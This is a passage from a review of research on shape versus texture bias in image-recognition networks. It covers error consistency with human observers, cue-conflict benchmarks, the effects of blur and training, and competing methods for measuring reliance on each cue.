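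The main new measure is error consistency. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of the images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Error consistency measures how far the real agreement exceeds this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two are both right or both wrong on 78% of the images, κ is (0.78 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance, and negative values mean one tends to succeed where the other fails. The benchmark averages κ over people, strengths and image sets. It leaves out the easiest condition of each graded set. It also leaves out any condition in which people averaged below 20% correct, because errors made by guessing show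 little about how people see.

By then, the best models had matched or passed people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still made different errors from people. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy, 83%, but a κ of only 0.17. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 56% and a κ of 0.21. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, had the highest κ, 0.28, and an accuracy of 71%.

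Models resembled each other more than they resembled people. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two CNNs trained on ImageNet, and 0.44 between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

None of the 52 models reached the human shape bias, though vision transformers scored higher than most CNNs. Networks trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool them also scored higher than most CNNs, and the stronger this training was, the higher their shape bias. But a higher shape bias did not always come with human-like robustness. The same training made these networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

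On the cue-conflict images, the benchmark's scoring rule links shape bias to error consistency. The benchmark counts any answer other than the shape as an error, as does *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), so a network that correctly names the elephant skin on a cat gets the image wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced error consistency (κ) for comparing people with CNNs, reports a κ of 0.07 on these images for a network with a shape bias of 21%, and 0.20 for one with 81%. Some of the difference may come from accuracy alone, because people mostly name the shape and κ cannot reach its maximum when two accuracies are far apart.

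### Very large and generative models

The gap in shape bias between vision models and people nearly closed in 2023. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports a shape bias of 87% for its model, ViT-22B, the highest on record at the time. The model was pretrained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Later that year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, reported still higher scores from models made to draw pictures. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image that fits a written description. Jaini and colleagues turned them into classifiers:

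1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise while it follows the description "A bad photo of a cat", and repeat this for each of the other 15 categories.
3. Measure the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between each result and the original image. (Stable Diffusion makes the comparison on a compressed version of the image.)
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, add up the differences with more weight on the lighter noise, and choose the category with the smallest total.

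The third model, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece, so it can calculate directly how probable an image is under each description. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. The ten people in the original experiment had shape biases between 92% and 99%.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
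| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one description per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

A higher shape bias often doesn't come with higher scores on the other two measures. The two rows for CLIP describe the same trained model. Its shape bias was 57% when it was given 80 descriptions of each category, such as differently worded captions, and 80% when it was given only one, but with one description it was less accurate and its errors were slightly less human-like. Parti's shape bias was close to that of humans, but it was barely more accurate than ResNet-50.

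Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise caused the high scores. Noise hides fine detail, including most texture, more than it hides an object's overall form. Across 60 models, those that did better on blurred pictures also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation of 0.59). When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy and error consistency fell, so noise can reproduce the high shape bias without making a network's errors more human-like.

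### The effect of blur

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the test images from 224 pixels across to 64, because the version of Imagen they used works at that size. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does.

To test whether a loss of fine detail could explain Imagen's advantage, Wolff and colleagues blurred or shrank the test images given to an open version of CLIP, which does not generate images. The people it was compared with had seen sharp images. Without blur, the model had a shape bias of 60% and a κ, which measures how consistent its errors are with people's, of 0.28. Its shape bias rose as the images were blurred or shrunk further, enough to account for Imagen's advantage. Its κ rose to 0.35 with images reduced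 to 64 pixels and to 0.37 with moderate blur, the highest value reported for any model, but fell with stronger blur. They also used an algorithm to search for the image filter that made the model's errors most human-like, and the best filter it found also removed fine detail.

In this experiment, the blur removed much of the texture that the network would otherwise have used, but the features it had learned stayed the same. A rise in shape bias can therefore come from the test image rather than from what a model has learned.

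Wolff and colleagues suggest that blur makes the errors more human-like because the human eye and the early stages of vision also filter out some fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. The blur that gave the highest κ was close to the one that best matched measurements of this filtering. Blurring may thus correct for a difference in the detail available to people and the network before recognition begins.

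Shrinking can't explain the results of the other two generative models, which received images enlarged to 256 pixels (Parti) and 512 pixels (Stable Diffusion). Both compress an image before processing it, which may also remove detail, but their training could matter too. These models differ from CLIP in size, design and training data, so comparing them with CLIP does not show which difference is responsible.

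Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 copies of one CNN that differed only in their training goal. Each copy was trained with a different balance between labelling pictures correctly and estimating how probable the pictures themselves were, set by a number α from 0 (labels only) to 1 (pictures only). Shape bias, error consistency and the results of four other comparisons with people were all most human-like at intermediate values of α. The training goal therefore affects these results when everything else stays the same, but more generative training does not always make a model more human-like.

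They put the average κ between two people at about 0.39. Wolff and colleagues say their blurred model halved the remaining gap to people, which implies a human value of about 0.43. By either figure, the best model's errors on this benchmark are now nearly as human-like as another person's.

Blur during training can change what a network learns. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that imitated how human eyesight develops. The first pictures imitated a newborn's sight, with blur, faint colours and only the strongest contrasts, and later ones became clearer over a simulated 25 years. All the test images were sharp, so blur in the test could not have caused a higher shape bias.

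A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. With the settings that favoured shape most, Lu and colleagues raised its shape bias to 90%, slightly above the 88% they give for children aged four to six, but its accuracy fell. A milder setting raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65%, and one in between raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points. On a smaller set of photographs, the strongest setting gave a shape bias of 94%. These were the highest scores in their comparison, which included much larger models, though Imagen scored higher, at 99%.

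Blur alone raised the network's shape bias from 34% to 41%, while reduced contrast alone raised it to 73%. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts mostly trace an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly trace its texture. When they shuffled the order of the developmental stages, the network chose by shape less often.

### Rendered objects with and without shading

Style transfer can leave traces of an object's original surface, such as a cat's eyes, while filling a silhouette with texture removes everything inside the object's outline. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided both problems by using computer models of objects. They chose 100 models from the ShapeNet library, ten each of fish, elephants, butterflies, birds, bears, helmets, mailboxes, bathtubs, mugs and phones.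 They rendered each object in white on a black background from 12 directions, then multiplied each pixel's brightness by the colour of one of 100 textures.

The set contains 120,000 images (100 objects × 12 directions × 100 textures). In each image, a texture covers the object, but the object's shading and the shadows on its surface remain. A matching set without shading has the same textures on flat silhouettes.

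Cutler and colleagues tested five networks and 125 students. Three of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary pictures, one on both painted and ordinary pictures, and one on blurred pictures. The other two were the vision transformers ViT and Swin. The students were told to name the shape and ignore the texture in one block of trials, and to do the reverse in the next. The networks received no such instruction and gave one answer per image, which matched the shape, the texture or neither.

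| | Shape correct, no shading | Shape correct, with shading | Texture correct, no shading | Texture correct, with shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, told which cue to name | 87% | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| Networks, average | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |

Cutler and colleagues report the networks' texture bias, which is 100% minus their shape bias. It averaged 44% without shading and 30% with shading, equivalent to shape biases of 56% and 70%. Swin was the only network to favour texture, and only without shading.

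Since the students were told which cue to name, their scores show how well they could name each cue, not which one they preferred. Their 87% for shape and 56% for texture come from separate tasks, so putting them into the formula for shape bias would give a score of 61%, hardly above the networks' 56%, that would not be meaningful. How often people and networks named the shape can be compared, though the networks had no reason to ignore texture. Cutler and colleagues answer that people named the shape more often than any network named either the shape or the texture, so no network would have matched people even if its texture answers had counted as correct.

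ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the original cue-conflict images and 56% on these without shading. One likely reason is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, whereas these objects stand out against black. The silhouettes in the 2018 control experiment also kept the texture inside the outline, and they too weakened the networks' preference for texture.

Training on painted pictures made little difference here. Without shading, the ResNet-50 trained on both photographs and Stylized-ImageNet had a texture bias of 42%, compared with 44% for the standard one. The earlier jump from 22% to 81% is not exactly comparable, because that network was trained on painted pictures alone. Still, the small difference is a reason to doubt that a large gain on images made by style transfer would fully carry over to other kinds of image.

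The task may also have encouraged the students to use shape. They sorted objects into broad categories, such as bird or mug, which people distinguish mainly by shape. People use texture more for finer distinctions, and ImageNet requires networks to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Cutler and colleagues suggest that the need for such fine distinctions is one reason networks give texture more weight.

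### Familiar and unfamiliar views

Shading can help recognition by revealing an object's three-dimensional form, or simply by making the picture look more like pictures seen before. To separate these effects, Cutler and colleagues compared canonical views, in which the object faces the viewer or stands in profile, with noncanonical views, in which it faces away and often hides its most distinctive parts. An elephant's outline is hard to recognize from behind, so if shading reveals form, it should help most with noncanonical views. If shading only makes the picture look more familiar, it should help at least as much with canonical views.

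In a second experiment, 131 students named only the shape. They scored 95% on canonical views with or without shading, but on noncanonical views shading raised their score from 85% to 94%. Shading added 12 points to the networks' scores on canonical views and 8 on noncanonical ones, and all five networks gained more on canonical views. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, which they have been exposed to more often in photographs taken from the usual angles.

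The human results support this argument less strongly than they appear to. People already scored 95% on the easier view without shading, which left little room to improve, so shading could have been equally useful for both views and still raised scores only on the harder one. The networks had room to improve on both, so this ceiling can't explain their larger gain on canonical views.

Cutler and colleagues then trained ViT further to name the shapes of the shaded objects, whose textures no longer helped. Adjusting only its final layer, which weighs features the network already extracts, raised its accuracy on these shapes from 62% to 98%, and it named 83% of the unshaded ones. The network had therefore already been extracting much of the information it needed but giving it too little weight.

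After all its layers were trained on canonical views only, ViT correctly named 97% of the unshaded shapes from noncanonical views, while the students named 85%. However, the training and test images showed the same 100 objects. The network may have learned the outlines of the ten elephants in that set, and the test does not measure how well it would recognise other elephants.

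## What the shape-bias score measures

The shape-bias score measures how often a network classifies an image by shape rather than texture when style transfer has made the two indicate different classes. It counts only the images that the network assigns to one of those two classes. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from such cue-conflict images that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects by local texture, while people use global shape. This conclusion is broader than the score supports, because the score does not show whether a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, or whether a network that ignores texture uses the shape of the whole object.

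Researchers have disputed both points since 2022. Burgert and colleagues removed cues from photographs one at a time and found that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, used the same general method but concluded that CNNs depend more on texture.

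### Three objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues object, first, that style transfer carried colour and pieces of outline into the 2018 images along with texture. In one image of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs are visible, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to their outline.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, one bottle is an object, but many bottles side by side are a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues (2025) define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks uses texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

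Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. For a range of CNNs and ViTs, they compared accuracy on each category in the cue-conflict images with accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks' shape answers were related mainly to the edge drawings and hardly to the silhouettes, while their texture answers were related to shape as well. If the separation were clean, networks that did well on a category's silhouettes and edge drawings would also name its shape well in the cue-conflict images, and their texture answers would be unrelated to either.

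The second objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up local evidence from the whole picture, so it gets more evidence for the texture category. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already tested this idea in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, using a method from child psychology. A child sees an object with a made-up name, such as "dax", and then two more objects, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. From about the age of two, children tend to call the one with the same shape a dax. For networks, the researchers compared the internal activity that each image produced. They counted a shape choice if the activity for the first image was closer to that for the shape match than to that for the texture match. Unlike the 2018 score, theirs included every trial.

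One experiment faded the background of the 2018 images to white in six steps. With the full background, a ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. Vision transformers, including CLIP, chose shape in 70% to 80% of white-background trials. A ResNet-50 trained without labels chose shape in nearly all of them.

The shape match had exactly the same outline as the first image, in the same place. An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape quite strongly, which suggests that overlapping pixels explained part of the result. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. Even so, the test shows that networks can match two copies of one outline, which is easier than recognising that two different cats have the same kind of shape.

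In another experiment, with 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 textures, networks chose shape less often, and some chose texture more often than shape when the objects were large. But ImageNet training made both a ResNet-50 and a ViT choose shape more often on these images than their untrained versions did.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried white backgrounds in their control experiment with texture-filled silhouettes, and CNNs still favoured texture, though less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette erases everything inside it, such as a cat's eyes, and may add recognisable parts of another object. Their own images kept the interior produced by style transfer. Cutler and colleagues also kept texture off the background in their rendered objects, and a ResNet-50 slightly favoured shape. Textured backgrounds are therefore a well-supported explanation of why networks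 score so low on the 2018 images, but they do not explain why people, who saw the same backgrounds, still chose shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background.

The third objection is that the human participants may have favoured shape because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon looked like the picture. The control in which people had to identify the texture does not rule this out, because it used the same icons. Participants in that control took longer to answer (a median of 942 milliseconds, against 828 with neutral instructions), which could be because the textures were hard to recognise or because they were hard to match to outlines.

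The textures were hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the 2018 images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. If people recognised the two cues independently at these rates and chose at random when they recognised both, they would name the shape in 62% of images and the texture in 26%, for a shape bias of 71%. The reported shape bias was 96%, so poor textures probably explain only part of it. The comparison is rough because the 42% comes from an online survey and the 96% from images flashed briefly in a darkened booth. None of these studies repeated the original experiment with category names in place of icons, so the effect of the icons is unknown.

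### Ignoring texture without using the whole shape

The score treats shape and texture as the only two options, so a network that stops following texture appears to follow shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* that a network can also use small details that survive a change of style. They found that when a network trained on painted images was given a picture of an owl, its answer depended heavily on the owl's eye.

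To test for global shape directly, they took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts it until the statistics of its filter responses match those of the photograph. These are the same statistics that style transfer uses for texture, so the fur or feathers survive but the layout does not. The network then has to pick the original out of the three images. For each image *i*, Wen and colleagues calculate its average difference from the other two:

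*D*(*i*) = average over the other images *j* of [1 − cos(*F*(*i*), *F*(*j*))]

where *F*(*i*) is the list of numbers that the network's final layer produces for image *i*, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The image with the largest *D* counts as the network's choice. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

People who saw the three images for 800 milliseconds picked the most different one correctly 85.5% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 scored 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape bias of the models tested. ViTs trained with labels did no better than CNNs. A ViT trained to fill in hidden patches of images scored 93.7%, above the human average, so the training task mattered more than the architecture.

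The scrambled images look unlike any photograph, so a person could pick out the original because it looks normal, without recognising the object in it. Scrambling also breaks up an object's parts, not just their arrangement. For a network, the test measures how much its features change when the layout is removed, and a network could score poorly and still use shape to classify images. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a higher shape bias means greater sensitivity to global shape. Wen and colleagues also trained networks to treat scrambled images as separate categories, which did make them more sensitive to layout. They found that this improved different abilities from training on painted images, and that the two methods could be combined.

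### What the ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues object to the formula as well as the images, because a network that hardly recognises shape or texture can get the same ratio as one that recognises both well. In their results, the score rose misleadingly for a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. Its shape bias was 74% on the 2018 images, against 22% for the standard version, but it was worse than the standard version at recognising objects from their outlines alone.

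They also object to the limited choice of answers. Suppose a network's top three labels for an image are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order. If cat and dog are permitted categories but rabbit is not, the 2018 method counts the answer as cat. On the 2018 images, the average CNN named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% when only the 16 categories counted. With all of ImageNet's labels allowed, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. ResNet-50's shape bias, which is a ratio, fell only from 22% to just under 20%.

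Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself. It has ten categories that people know by their form, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know by their surface, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images of each. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object, with no part of its outline. The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels:

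shape sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label) over the shape images

texture sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label) over the texture images

shape preference = shape sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

If the correct labels for three shape images rank first, second and hundredth, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 33%, because it gives no credit for the label ranked second. The preference formula is still a ratio, so it has the same weakness as the old one. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities beside it.

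The sensitivities behave sensibly in a simple check. A BagNet that sees only nine-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. People also found the new images clearer than the old ones. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Fleiss' kappa), was as follows:

| | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Correct on shape | Correct on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
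| 2018 images | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

Some of this difference comes from the task, because people had to find two cues in each old image but only one in each new image.

Each new image shows either a shape or a texture, such as the outline of an hourglass or a patchwork of strawberry skin, so the two cues no longer conflict. Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, against 0.77 on the 2018 images, and present the lower figure as more reliable. (The sensitivities in their tables, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) But the two figures measure different things, because a network could recognise hourglass outlines and strawberry skin equally well and still follow the texture whenever shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues answer that a preference means more when it rests on cues the network can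 recognise. That is a good reason to measure sensitivity first, but a conflict test is still needed afterwards.

The 0.49 also depends on the choice of categories, because harder textures would have lowered it. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, several of their findings disappeared. Their main evidence for the benchmark is that it measured a stronger shape preference in networks whose training should have produced one, such as those trained on painted pictures. The 2018 images and the alternatives by Tartaglini and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues did so less consistently. This evidence assumes that such training increases the use of shape, which the results of Wen and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

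### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether and measured reliance. They used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
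- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph, once, for 200 milliseconds. They then chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the labels in the right category had a combined probability above 50%. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

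| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
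| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched, so a network that depended only on texture should have done well. But the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the six-by-six grid. People's accuracy also fell most on that grid, though by much less. Longer training with more varied pictures raised the same ResNet-50's result from 28% to 62%, so its weakness was not built into the design. Modern training did not help two other CNNs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3. CLIP came closest to people on every cue except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

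Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once in several collections of everyday photographs. A ResNet-50 did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

The choice of photographs probably makes texture look less important than it is. Burgert and colleagues picked the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, adding a few by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A picture that a network finds very easy is likely to contain several good cues, so removing one has little effect. When they repeated the test across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. But it kept only 24% without local shape, and 88% of the categories lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. The exceptions included categories with distinctive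 textures, such as corn, zebras and stone walls. The selection therefore doesn't explain why removing local shape hurt accuracy more than removing texture. The larger loss without texture across all categories may partly reflect the finer labels, since surface detail helps to tell one breed of dog from another.

The 50% threshold also affects the results, because unfamiliar-looking pictures make a network less confident. When Burgert and colleagues took the category with the highest score instead, the results without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXt V2. ConvNeXt V2 is then almost level with people, so the remaining gap between people and the best CNNs depends on the scoring rule.

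A more serious problem is that shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only these boundaries onto the unshuffled photographs:

| | Grid | Boundaries only | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 4 × 4 | 96% | 86% |
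| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the boundaries do not explain the whole loss. But on the finer grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 points from the boundaries alone, about half of the 93 it lost to shuffling. Some of that loss may come from real damage to shape, because the lines cut across contours. The rest would be a reaction to the lines themselves, unrelated to how the network uses an object's shape. Modern training often includes pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in from other pictures, so it may also make networks less sensitive to such edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

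### Making the damage comparable

Even without false edges, comparing the two losses assumes that shuffling and smoothing are equally strong. Burgert and colleagues tested how much texture and shape each treatment preserves. They measured texture by local variation in brightness and the amount of fine detail, and shape by how closely edges and gradients match those of the original. A bilateral filter similar to the one in the experiment preserved 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Six-by-six shuffling preserved all of the texture and 18% of the shape. By these measures, shuffling removed much more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

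Jiang and colleagues argue that such percentages can't be compared either. If a picture moves five pixels to the side, its edges no longer line up with the original's and its shape score drops sharply, but anyone can still recognise the object. What matters for accuracy is how much a treatment blurs the differences between categories. To estimate that, they developed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI):

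1. Describe each picture by a long list of numbers that record the strength of patterns at different scales, in each colour channel and in 21 regions of the picture (the whole, its quarters and its sixteenths). A fixed formula does this, with no neural network involved.
2. Using the unaltered photographs, find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. This reduces each picture to a point in a space of at most 15 dimensions.
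3. Place the altered pictures in the same space, without adjusting it.
4. Compare how far apart the categories are with how spread out the pictures are within each category.

For category *k*, with *n*(*k*) pictures centred on the point *m*(*k*), and with *m* as the centre of all the pictures, the two kinds of spread are

*B* = sum over categories of *n*(*k*) × (distance from *m*(*k*) to *m*)²

*W* = sum over pictures of (distance from the picture to the centre of its own category)²

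The ratio *J* = *B* ÷ *W* is large when the categories form tight, well-separated groups. The index is the share of that separation which the treatment destroys:

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) ÷ *J*(clean)

In a simple case with one dimension and two pictures in each of two categories, the cows are at 10 and 12 and the horses at 0 and 2. The category centres are 11 and 1 and the overall centre is 6, so *B* = 4 × 5² = 100, *W* = 4 × 1² = 4 and *J* = 25. If blurring moves the cows to 7 and 9 and the horses to 3 and 5, the category centres become 8 and 4. *B* falls to 4 × 2² = 16, *W* stays at 4 and *J* falls to 4, so the SDI is 1 − 4 ÷ 25, or 0.84.

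Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which smoothly warps a picture, to weaken shape. They applied both at many strengths and plotted each network's remaining accuracy against the SDI. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

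If unequal damage had caused the earlier result, matching the treatments should have changed the order of the cues. The study's figures suggest that it didn't. The table shows the accuracy each CNN kept at one typical strength of each treatment, before matching.

| | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
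| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

Four of the five already lost more from blur. The main change from the earlier study was therefore in the treatments rather than the scale. Bending a picture keeps its contours continuous and adds no false edges, so an elephant's trunk becomes crooked, whereas shuffling cuts it into pieces. A network that relies on local contours could cope with bent pictures but fail on shuffled ones.

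It is also unclear how much shape the distortion removes. Jiang and colleagues support their choice by showing that it sharply lowers the edge and gradient scores. But they also show that these scores are unreliable when a picture shifts by only five pixels, and bending shifts most of a picture's pixels. Blur also weakened shape, leaving 79% on one measure and 57% on the other.

The index also has a statistical weakness. Jiang and colleagues fitted the space on the same 800 clean photographs that they used for *J*(clean). With up to 512 numbers per picture and only 50 pictures per category, the method can find combinations that separate these photographs partly by chance. Any alteration, even a harmless one, then moves the pictures away from their fitted positions and raises the SDI. If bending moves them further than blur does for the same real loss of separation, networks will appear to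 withstand bending better than they should. The error could also be in the opposite direction. Fitting the space on half of the photographs and measuring both values of *J* on the other half would show how large the error is. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and say that their conclusions depend on the treatments, networks, pictures and features they used.

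They also compared the CNNs with five vision transformers, which kept more accuracy on average at the same typical strengths: 84% against 68% under blur, and 84% against 72% under distortion. In a separate test, they used each network's features to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Altering the photographs given to the networks worsened the predictions, but less for the transformers. The people had seen only the unaltered photographs, so this shows that the transformers' features were more stable, not that human brains respond to blurred or distorted pictures in the same way.

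### Which findings contradict each other

The 2018 result about preference still stands for the 2018 images. Tartaglini and colleagues found an even stronger preference for texture when they left the backgrounds unchanged. Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did not test new images with conflicting cues, so their findings about reliance and sensitivity do not overturn the 2018 result. One ResNet-50 can recognise outlines and textures about equally well, follow the texture when style transfer spreads it over the whole picture, and lose most of its accuracy on images with cut-up contours. The title of the 2025 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, contradicts the 2018 title only if "biased" means the same in both.

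Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about how much an ImageNet-trained CNN relies on shape and on texture in photographs. Their measurements are still compatible, because cutting contours may do more harm than smoothing surfaces while bending contours does less harm than blurring. Burgert and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced both the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and the shuffled pieces with rotated ones, so the change from cutting to bending is the likelier source of the disagreement. To settle it, researchers would need to apply all of these treatments to the same networks and place them on one scale fitted to separate photographs. They would still have to decide whether a bent contour counts as the same shape.

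Studies also disagree about the effect of training on painted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues argued that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information from distant parts of a picture, and the poor results of BagNets on that set support their argument. Wen and colleagues found that a network trained this way was less sensitive to a picture's layout than an ordinary network. The results of Kim and colleagues fall in between. A ResNet-50 trained on both painted and ordinary pictures had a shape sensitivity of 0.73, against 0.56 for the standard one. But their outline drawings contain both an object's overall form and the contours of its parts, so the gain could come from either.

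The 2018 and 2025 studies both describe a standard ResNet-50 as recognising objects mainly from small regions of the picture, so they are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shapes, and Burgert and colleagues found that the network depends far more on the contours of parts than on the arrangement of large pieces.

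## Tests of whether models see an object's overall shape

A model can recognise a cat by its local shape, such as its pointed ears, or by its configural shape, which is how its ears, back, legs and tail fit together. Models can usually classify photographs without using this arrangement. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, a standard CNN kept 83% of its accuracy, probably because one piece can still show a head or a wheel. This result doesn't show whether the network could use the arrangement if the parts alone weren't enough to identify the object.

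In an early study, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs were sensitive to features of shape that matter to people, and that their responses matched people's judgements of shape on several sets of images. The networks also named about 40% of silhouettes correctly. But a cat's silhouette includes its ears as well as its overall shape, so the networks could have recognised it from either.

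### Silhouettes and scrambled outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, started from the difficulty that a network may extract an object's shape but still classify the object by another cue that carries more weight. They call this the latency problem.

Their first experiment was a conflict test. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Its top answer was the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture for 4. The correct shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000 on average. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, says that the networks classified these pictures by texture, but VGG-19 recognised neither cue well in this test.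 It gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manmade objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

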